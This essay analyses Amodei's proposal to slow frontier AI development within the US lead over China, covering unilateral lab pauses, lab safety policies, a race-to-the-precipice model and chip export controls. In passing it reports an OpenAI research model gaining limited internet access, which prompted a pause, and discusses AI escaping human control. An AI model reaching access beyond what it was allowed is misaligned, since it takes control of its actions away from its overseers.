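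The rule also allows less time than Amodei wants. He hoped for a year or two, about the same as the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had hoped for in May, but in July Anthropic estimated the lead at six to nine months. Making up the difference would require a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. The essay therefore also calls for Washington to ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

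The rule may be too strict, though, because it assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace while American labs slowed down. If their progress depends partly on American discoveries, they would slow down too. If every two months of American delay set them back one month, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of 14 months.

American labs might also regain a lead they had used up by slowing down. If they have the 1.9-fold advantage in research speed that Parrack estimates, a leading American lab working at full speed would need about eight months to go from level with Chinese labs to seven months ahead. That is probably optimistic, because by the same reasoning the lead should have grown since 2023, but measured in months it has shrunk. Chinese labs have evidently offset much of the American advantage by copying and by developing ideas of their own.

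Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI could escape human control but treating the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they didn't, they could use it to dominate. In the same passage, Amodei contrasts the Chinese projects with American companies that are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, the risks of AI acting against its developers' intentions. That contrast is harder to defend, because the incident that had alarmed him happened at an American company.

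### Washington's answer

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

President Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump also called the labs' warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference. Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, had business reasons to dislike the essay, because it called for slower development and a ban on selling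 powerful chips to China. Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation, but *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026) notes that he gave no specifics.

Trump and Amodei both want America to stay ahead of China. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, while Amodei would give up most or all of it to work on safety. Trump's remark that America is winning doesn't show which of them is right.

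Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned against falling behind before the essay appeared. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. On September 8 he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026)). Amodei cited him approvingly four days later. A slowdown that stayed within the lead would fit Bessent's warning, but he had not said how much of the lead he would accept losing. In October he criticized AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, as International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported.

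David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told labs that were frightened of their unreleased models to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hinder newer competitors, and pointed out that a lab could face enormous liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is right that no law stops a lab from delaying its own model, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and an agreement among all of them may well need the government's permission. His suspicion that regulation would entrench the big labs is also hard to reconcile with that of Trump, who asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

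Karpf, by contrast, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei's second step does give governments a role, though in September he left much of it undefined.

### Beijing's answer and the summits

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan observes that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, then collected objections from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecom industry commentator, said Amodei was trying to hold China back and widen the American lead while admitting that he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

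A state newspaper chose these critics, but Xiang describes the plan accurately. An American critic made much the same complaint. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

The two governments had already agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump visited China in May. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline was apparently not yet working, since Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported on October 3 that Washington was going to propose an emergency system.

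Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

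Neither summit produced an agreement to slow down. A hotline is still useful, because a swarm of American AI agents that broke into Chinese servers could look like a deliberate attack. A hotline doesn't slow either side's progress, so agreeing to one is little evidence that either would accept a limit.

### November's proposals

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wrote that a new White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Two months earlier, the White House had called the danger a hoax.

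He did not use China as a reason for weak rules. He wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed letting companies escape liability by complying with it, which counts against the suspicion that he wanted regulation as protection from lawsuits. He answered the objection that China would catch up by saying that America had other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He backed three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

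Amodei leaves a conflict unresolved in his November essay. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If American labs had used up their whole lead and still could not control their next model, the rule about China would require them to continue, but Anthropic's promise might require it to stop. Amodei seems to answer that good work can make the risks very small, in which case the conflict would never arise. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

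On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2025 Altman had called heavy-handed government approval disastrous. He now proposed that labs prove their safeguards before going further, though to a standard agreed on by the labs themselves.

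OpenAI's limit depends on human ability and safeguards, while Amodei's depends on how far behind Chinese labs are. The two limits could conflict if a Chinese lab approached a limit that American labs were not yet ready to pass.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could easily game it. If those problems could be solved, a shared yardstick would also help measure the American lead, because anyone can run such a test on a Chinese open-weight model.

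### What the labs changed their minds about

Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI was improving, how badly it could behave, and how much researchers could learn by taking more time. His view of China hardly changed. In May Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", a sentence that would fit in either of his essays. His remedies for China are also the same.

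He had already raised the idea of using the lead for safety with ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said then that getting both countries to stop would require evidence of shared danger, and the Hugging Face incident is the best candidate so far for that evidence. The incident convinced him that American labs should slow down, but not that America should do so regardless of what China did.

OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its views on safety have changed a great deal since Altman's testimony, and Shultz noted reports that Altman would attend the state dinner for Xi. Neither shows that Altman now thinks a Chinese lead would be less dangerous, since he may instead have come to fear American AI more.

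### What China would have to accept

The first two steps do not need China's consent. American labs could admit evaluators and give up several months of their lead even if Beijing denounced the plan. The title of Goertzel (2026), *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, suggests that the slowdown was planned to fail, but that charge fits only the third step well, because a slowdown longer than the lead requires China to slow down too.

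Chinese leaders might have reasons to agree. The November *Qiushi* essay acknowledged that runaway AI could threaten human survival. If AI research is starting to compound, a follower with a ninth of the compute could also expect to fall further behind, so a freeze might suit it better than a race. Bessent made a related argument in June, saying that China was willing to discuss AI because America was ahead.

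But the terms are poor for China. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it negotiates. Easing those controls is the concession Beijing has the most obvious reason to want. Washington could offer it, but more chips for China would shorten the American lead, which by Amodei's rule determines how far American labs can slow down on their own.

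A longer lead could also frighten China instead of persuading it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were nearing AGI. Amodei sees the lead as time for safety work, but Chinese leaders could conclude from it that they have little time left to act.

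*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause on frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The previous month he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so he had either softened his view or named a condition he did not expect anyone to meet.

Export controls would make that condition harder to meet. To verify a freeze, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips Chinese labs have and how the labs are using them. A lab that had smuggled its chips, or rented them abroad through a front company, would have to reveal them to the government trying to cut off its supply. As part of an agreement, Washington could promise not to confiscate the chips or punish the lab, but it would then be tolerating some of the smuggling Amodei wants it to stop.

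## What one lab's decision does to the gap

Amodei's rule bases the limit on a slowdown on American labs' collective lead over Chinese ones, but a single company usually decides whether to slow down. In his November essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this a substantial delay in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The distance between American labs matters a great deal for the national lead.

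### A bound on the loss

Suppose the leading American lab is g months ahead of the next one and stops for T months, while every other lab continues at the same pace. The leader now reaches each new capability T months later than it would have. The second lab still reaches it g months after the leader's original date. The United States has the capability as soon as either lab does, so the American frontier slips by at most the smaller of the two numbers:

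slip ≤ min(T, g)

If g is 2 months, T is 6 months and the national lead over China is 7 months, the national lead falls to 5 months, not to 1. The company loses more ground, going from 2 months ahead of its nearest rival to 4 months behind.

The same reasoning covers other cases. The numbers below are also illustrative, and they assume a third American lab 3 months behind the leader.

| Who stops for six months | American frontier slips by | Lead over China |
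|---|---|---|
| Only the second lab | 0 months | 7 months |
| Only the leading lab | 2 months | 5 months |
| The leading two labs | 3 months | 4 months |
| All American labs | 6 months | 1 month |

A lab that isn't in first place can therefore stop without changing the frontier. When its executives say that they can't pause because of China, they may be describing a loss to the company that would barely affect the country.

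*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for a pause. If so, the US would lose less than a month of its lead over China, however long Anthropic stopped. But the world would also gain little time, since another lab would build the same dangerous system within weeks. This is a serious objection to Anthropic stopping alone, and it would apply even if China had no AI labs.

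### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. Even if OpenAI was leading other US labs by more than that and made no progress on any of those days, a seven-month national lead would have shrunk to a little over six months. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of the training.

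No available measurement could detect a change of that size, because two ways of scoring Kimi K3 gave lags about three months apart. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI can stop and restart, but they don't show how much stopping narrowed the gap, and they are weak evidence of what a six-month pause would do.

Anthropic's delay is longer but may be less complete. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and chips on post-training, as it would have anyway. Outsiders can't tell, though Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to.

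The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This affects the gap because a stolen model could give a Chinese lab the whole American lead at once. If the lead is seven months and the delay shortens it by six weeks, the delay must make such a theft about 21 percentage points less likely to offset the loss. If another American lab is only two weeks behind, the country loses at most two weeks, and a reduction of about 7 points is enough.

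Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so each wait should delay progress by less than 14 days.

### When other labs react

The bound assumes that everyone else keeps the same pace, which is unlikely during a long pause.

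Chinese labs learn from American releases, so a pause would probably slow them too. If they lost half a month for every month the American frontier slipped, the lead in the first example would fall from 7 months to 6 instead of 5.

The effect on the gap depends on what the lab stops doing. If it stops training but keeps selling its current model, other labs can distill that model as well as before. If it finishes a new model and keeps it private, they can't distill it, but the lab still has the capability. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. This could delay Chinese labs without slowing American research, but only until another American lab releases a model that is as good.

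American labs also learn from each other, which can make the bound too low. A second lab that has kept up by copying the leader may slow down once it has nobody to copy, and the frontier could then slip by more than g. But researchers frustrated by a pause may leave for competitors and take their ideas with them, which would speed those labs up.

Investors could also move their money to a lab that keeps going. There was no clear sign of this when Amodei announced the delay, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. But many things affect a single morning's share price, and investors might react differently to a delay longer than six weeks.

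AI-driven research could make a small lead grow. The bound therefore depends on how long after the leader the second lab would reach the capability in question. If a two-month lead would have grown to five by then, a six-month pause could set the country back five months. But the Chinese labs might fall further behind for the same reason, so the country could absorb a longer delay and still be ahead.

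If all American labs pause together, the US lead over China shrinks by the full length of the pause unless Chinese labs slow down as well. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a joint slowdown, or a law that imposes one, than against a pause by one company.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one lab stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. If nobody follows, the national loss stays within the bound. If everyone follows, the loss is larger, but every lab gains time for safety work. Irving admits that a conditional pause is difficult because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

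A pause might also change what China does. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try hard to negotiate. If China's leaders proved determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to them. The bound assumes a fixed Chinese pace, so we can't use it to tell whether the signal would work.

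### What the safety policies say about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, considers what happens if "another frontier AI model developer" develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. It would also have to:

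- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

A lab cannot invoke the clause merely because it fears that a competitor might do something reckless. The condition about staying more protective may be easy to meet, however, if the other developer has published an open-weight model. Anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards, so almost any protection would be stronger. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint on the lab.

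Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its old policy had committed it to pausing development if it could not meet the required safeguards, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

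Three conditional commitments remain. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The third, about copying a competitor's better safeguard, has no such limit.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
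| All competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. According to Amodei, stopping is hardest and racing is most dangerous in close races like this. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2.

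The clauses in both companies' policies mention no country. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads depends mostly on American competitors. If American labs are a few months apart and Chinese labs are 6 to 12 months behind, OpenAI or Google will end Anthropic's "significant lead" long before a Chinese lab does. Chinese labs matter more to the promise to match competitors' safety, since a single Chinese lab with weak protections could release Anthropic from it. A Chinese lab could also trigger OpenAI's clause by publishing a dangerous open-weight model, but so could Meta. The companies' reason for not binding themselves is competition in general, which would apply even if all their competitors were American.

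### A model of the race

The mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps explain why a close competitor matters whatever its nationality. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

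A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

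s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A larger μ leads to more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, values chosen here as an illustration:

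| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. But when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

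When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Here e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. This result supports Amodei's claim that a lead allows caution, but only the lead over the nearest rival counts. Chip controls that hold back Chinese labs would do little for the safety of a lab with an American competitor close behind, unless that lab minds losing to an American lab much less than to a Chinese one.

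That is a problem for any lab that plans to race ahead and then spend its lead on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks a version of this plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under it, the more careful companies would accelerate, build dangerous AI first, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Buterin says this plan is gentler in tone than openly nationalist plans to win the race but amounts to much the same thing. Both assume that "we are the good guys". If CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead, Anthropic would have less than a month for safety work before others caught up.

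Telling a lab that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster raises e in the model, and with it the risk that every team accepts. Better information about rivals may also raise that risk, but Amodei's rule needs that information, and so would any agreement with China. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model's numbers can't be applied directly to real labs. It has one finish line and one winner, with no copying, catching up or pausing. Every team feels the same enmity toward every other. Safety only slows a team down in the model, whereas security work at a real lab can also protect its lead. The teams differ only in capability, so the model cannot represent a lab that is more careful by conviction. If one of five ignorant teams drops out in the example above, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent, but a lab that thinks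 it is the most careful of the five would expect its own exit to raise that chance.

### The case for staying in front

The labs' best reply is that a leading lab, besides adding to the national lead, can show that a safety practice works, influence laws and technical standards, and give the government early access to powerful models and people who understand them. If a more careful lab gives up first place, the American frontier may slip by only two months, but a less careful lab will then be leading it.

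Amodei calls his version of this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and competes for staff partly on its reputation for responsibility. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

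A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that if advanced AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60 percent when anyone else does, Anthropic would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every lab can believe that the 80 percent applies to itself. The comparison also leaves out how much Anthropic's participation speeds up other developers.

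Amodei admits this drawback, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes other labs to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, which does more harm than good if the best safety practices are still inadequate. He also wonders whether some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false idea of what attracts staff.

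Keeping its influence is a better reason for a lab to avoid a long pause than protecting the national lead, because a lab that stopped for a year could lose its best staff and the attention of policymakers in Washington. Influence is a weaker reason to avoid a short pause. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so a lab that slipped from first to a close second would keep some of its influence. And if other companies copy the practices that help Anthropic recruit, they might copy a pause too.

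## Whether labs use the argument when it costs them

Anthropic's six-week delay is useful evidence of what the company believes, because it gave competitors extra time. We learn much less about what companies believe when they cite China to support something that is also profitable for them.

If a company that sincerely fears a Chinese lead and one that only pretends to would each back a profitable measure 95 percent of the time, their support doesn't help an observer tell them apart. But if the measure is expensive, the sincere company might adopt it half the time and the pretender only 5 percent of the time. An observer who began at even odds should then be 91 percent confident that a company that adopts it is sincere. If the company doesn't adopt it, confidence in its sincerity should fall only from 50 to 34 percent, because sincere companies often balk at the cost too. These numbers are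 invented, but they illustrate why adopting an expensive measure is stronger evidence than declining one.

Whether a company follows the China argument against its own interests has to be judged by that company's version of the argument. A company that measures the US lead by worldwide adoption can sell to China without contradicting itself. An apparent sacrifice may also have hidden benefits for the company.

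### Anthropic's Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not sell in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operated, that were more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it didn't serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

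Anthropic's restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new in that it applied to ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which is too broad, since OpenAI's products were also unavailable there, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. Anthropic gave up customers like ByteDance and Shein, which Microsoft's cloud business serves as they expand abroad.

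An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026 Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars". The lost sales may have grown between the two statements, but both figures come from Anthropic, and neither specifies a period. The company raised $13 billion in September 2025, the month of the ban, so it could afford the loss, but the sum was still large and no law required Anthropic to give it up.

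*Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Anthropic expected to lose some business to rivals because of the ban. Chinese-owned companies that could no longer use Claude could buy another model, so the ban probably hurt Anthropic more than it hurt China. A lab that pauses alone would also lose business to rivals.

The ban also benefited Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its notice that Chinese-owned customers could distill its models and compete with American companies, and any business would want to stop a customer from copying its product. But a ban meant only to prevent copying could have been limited to AI developers, while this one covered every majority-Chinese-owned company, including those with no models to train. The ban also didn't stop the copying, if Anthropic is right that Alibaba ran its largest campaign through fake accounts the following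 spring.

In his later statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei cited the lost revenue as proof that Anthropic had defended America's lead "even when it is against the company's short-term interest". The ban may therefore have had some political value to Anthropic, though citing it didn't save the Pentagon contract. It is still the clearest case of an American lab giving up revenue for its position on China.

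### Chips for China

Nvidia has the most to lose from export controls. When Washington began to require licenses for the H20, a chip aimed at the Chinese market, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for inventory, as Jin and colleagues note. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls, according to Transformer.

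In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January. Officials had presumed that they would deny licenses for such chips, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) they judge each application individually. The main conditions are:

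- sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them;
- shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export;
- the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The department justified the change by citing American leadership. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The stated purpose of the rule's conditions is also to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. That is a very weak limit, because the United States has about nine times as much compute and could lose nearly all of that advantage before China overtook it.

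The limit of one chip sold to China for every two sold in America could still allow China to buy many more chips than it makes. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Even a modest number of H200s would be a large addition to Huawei's output.

China may not want Nvidia's H200 chips. Two days before the rule took effect, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200. If Beijing continued to reject the chips, it would weaken Sacks's own case for selling them, which is that Chinese AI companies would otherwise have more reason to use Chinese hardware. It would also mean the sales narrowed the gap less than opponents feared.

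Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips, which cost it almost nothing because it doesn't sell them. The controls may even help it, by holding back its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. OpenAI benefits in the same way. In March 2025 it asked the White House for strict rules on China and looser ones for friendly countries, and two months later it announced a data center in one of those countries. All three companies take positions on chips that suit their business, so those positions don't help anyone judge which company is right or sincere.

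Export controls on AI models cost the labs more directly. In June 2026, when Washington barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter. According to DW, they warned that the ban "risked America's AI leadership" by taking the strongest tools away from cybersecurity defenders. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, and some European lawmakers began talking about an American "kill switch".

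Opposing this ban is consistent with supporting chip controls, because the ban on foreign use covered allies. Scaring customers away also hurts the US lead if that lead depends on adoption. But the executives were also defending access to products their companies could use or sell, so the letter is another case in which the argument coincided with their interests.

### Protecting the models from theft

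Amodei, Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner have all treated an American lead as worth protecting, and a thief who copied a model's parameters could erase much of that lead at once. A lab that believed this would make theft very hard even for a state, which can recruit the lab's employees as well as hack its computers. That would mean letting fewer researchers handle the parameters, checking staff more closely and accepting slower work.

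Commey's model can be used to estimate what such protection is worth, since it adds up the rates at which attackers could get a substitute by different routes. For sophisticated attackers the total rate is 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 12.6 months. If theft accounted for 0.25 of that rate, making theft impossible would lengthen the average wait to about 17 months. The 0.25 is a guess, but a gain of more than four months would be large compared with the American lead.

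Labs have their own reasons to prevent theft, since a stolen model can become a competitor. But a lab bears only part of the harm. Consider a theft that would otherwise be certain and would do $10 billion of damage to the country, with the lab bearing a tenth of it. A lab that considered only its own losses would spend up to $1 billion to prevent the theft, when up to $10 billion would be justified. So it matters whether labs spend more on security than their own interest requires.

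In 2024, Altman called for better security at American labs, and Aschenbrenner complained that they were practically giving their research to China. Anthropic lost time to security work during its 2026 delay. It fixed more than 18,000 issues, but that doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in. The number also suggests that a lot of security work had waited while the company was moving faster. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence, because the company wasn't responding to the danger of theft.

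Security is a good test of the China argument because it protects the US lead under almost any definition of that lead. A lab that says it fears a Chinese lead can't easily argue that guarding its models would take too long.

### *When the chips are down*

*When the chips are down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used competition with China as an argument. Lu's article in Transformer, largely based on the paper, follows the argument from 2017 to Trump's second term. It compares what companies said in advertisements, policy papers and hearings with what they wanted from the government, and traces the grants, jobs and donations that connected them to officials.

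Companies used the race to support a wide range of policies, some of them contradictory. Under President Biden, people worried about AGI used it to argue for withholding chips from China. Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were among those who did the key work on the 2022 controls, and Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic. Under Trump, officials with ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel used the race to argue for fewer rules and wider sales of American technology. Samm Sacks of New America told Lu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done.

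Lu also points out that Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion during the years it warned about China, and that Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The timing suggests that the warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon might have bought the software anyway.

A larger limitation is that nearly all of Lu's examples are cases in which the argument helped the company using it. They show that the argument is useful, but not how often companies abandon it when following it would hurt their business. That would also require cases like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which the article doesn't mention. Lu does allow that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

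Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and supports the center where Lu is a resident journalist. The foundation's concern about AI catastrophes could make its grantees more willing to criticize racing. But it also funded some of the institutions that Lu credits with spreading the race story, including RAND, and it has close links to Anthropic. Lu discloses these ties and still criticizes the foundation's grantees, so a simple accusation of bias is hard to defend.

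The AI Now Institute separately reached a similar conclusion. It calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because the race brings them support from Washington and potentially from other governments that want to compete.

### The companies compared

The table covers episodes in which the China argument was relevant to a company's choice. In several, people disagree about which choice the argument supports, so the second column gives the most direct reading.

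| Company and episode | What the argument recommended | What that would cost the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons pledge, 2025 | Supplying democratic armed forces | Some staff goodwill, offset by new business | Dropped the pledge |
| Microsoft, Beijing lab, 2023–2026 | Ending research that strengthens Chinese AI, unless the staff would join rivals | Researchers and standing in China | Offered some staff moves abroad and kept the lab |
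| Meta, Llama, 2024–2025 | Keeping strong models from the Chinese army | Developers who build on Llama | Opposed export controls on open-weight models |
| Nvidia, chip sales, 2025–2026 | Withholding advanced chips, if compute decides the race | Billions of dollars in sales | Argued for selling |
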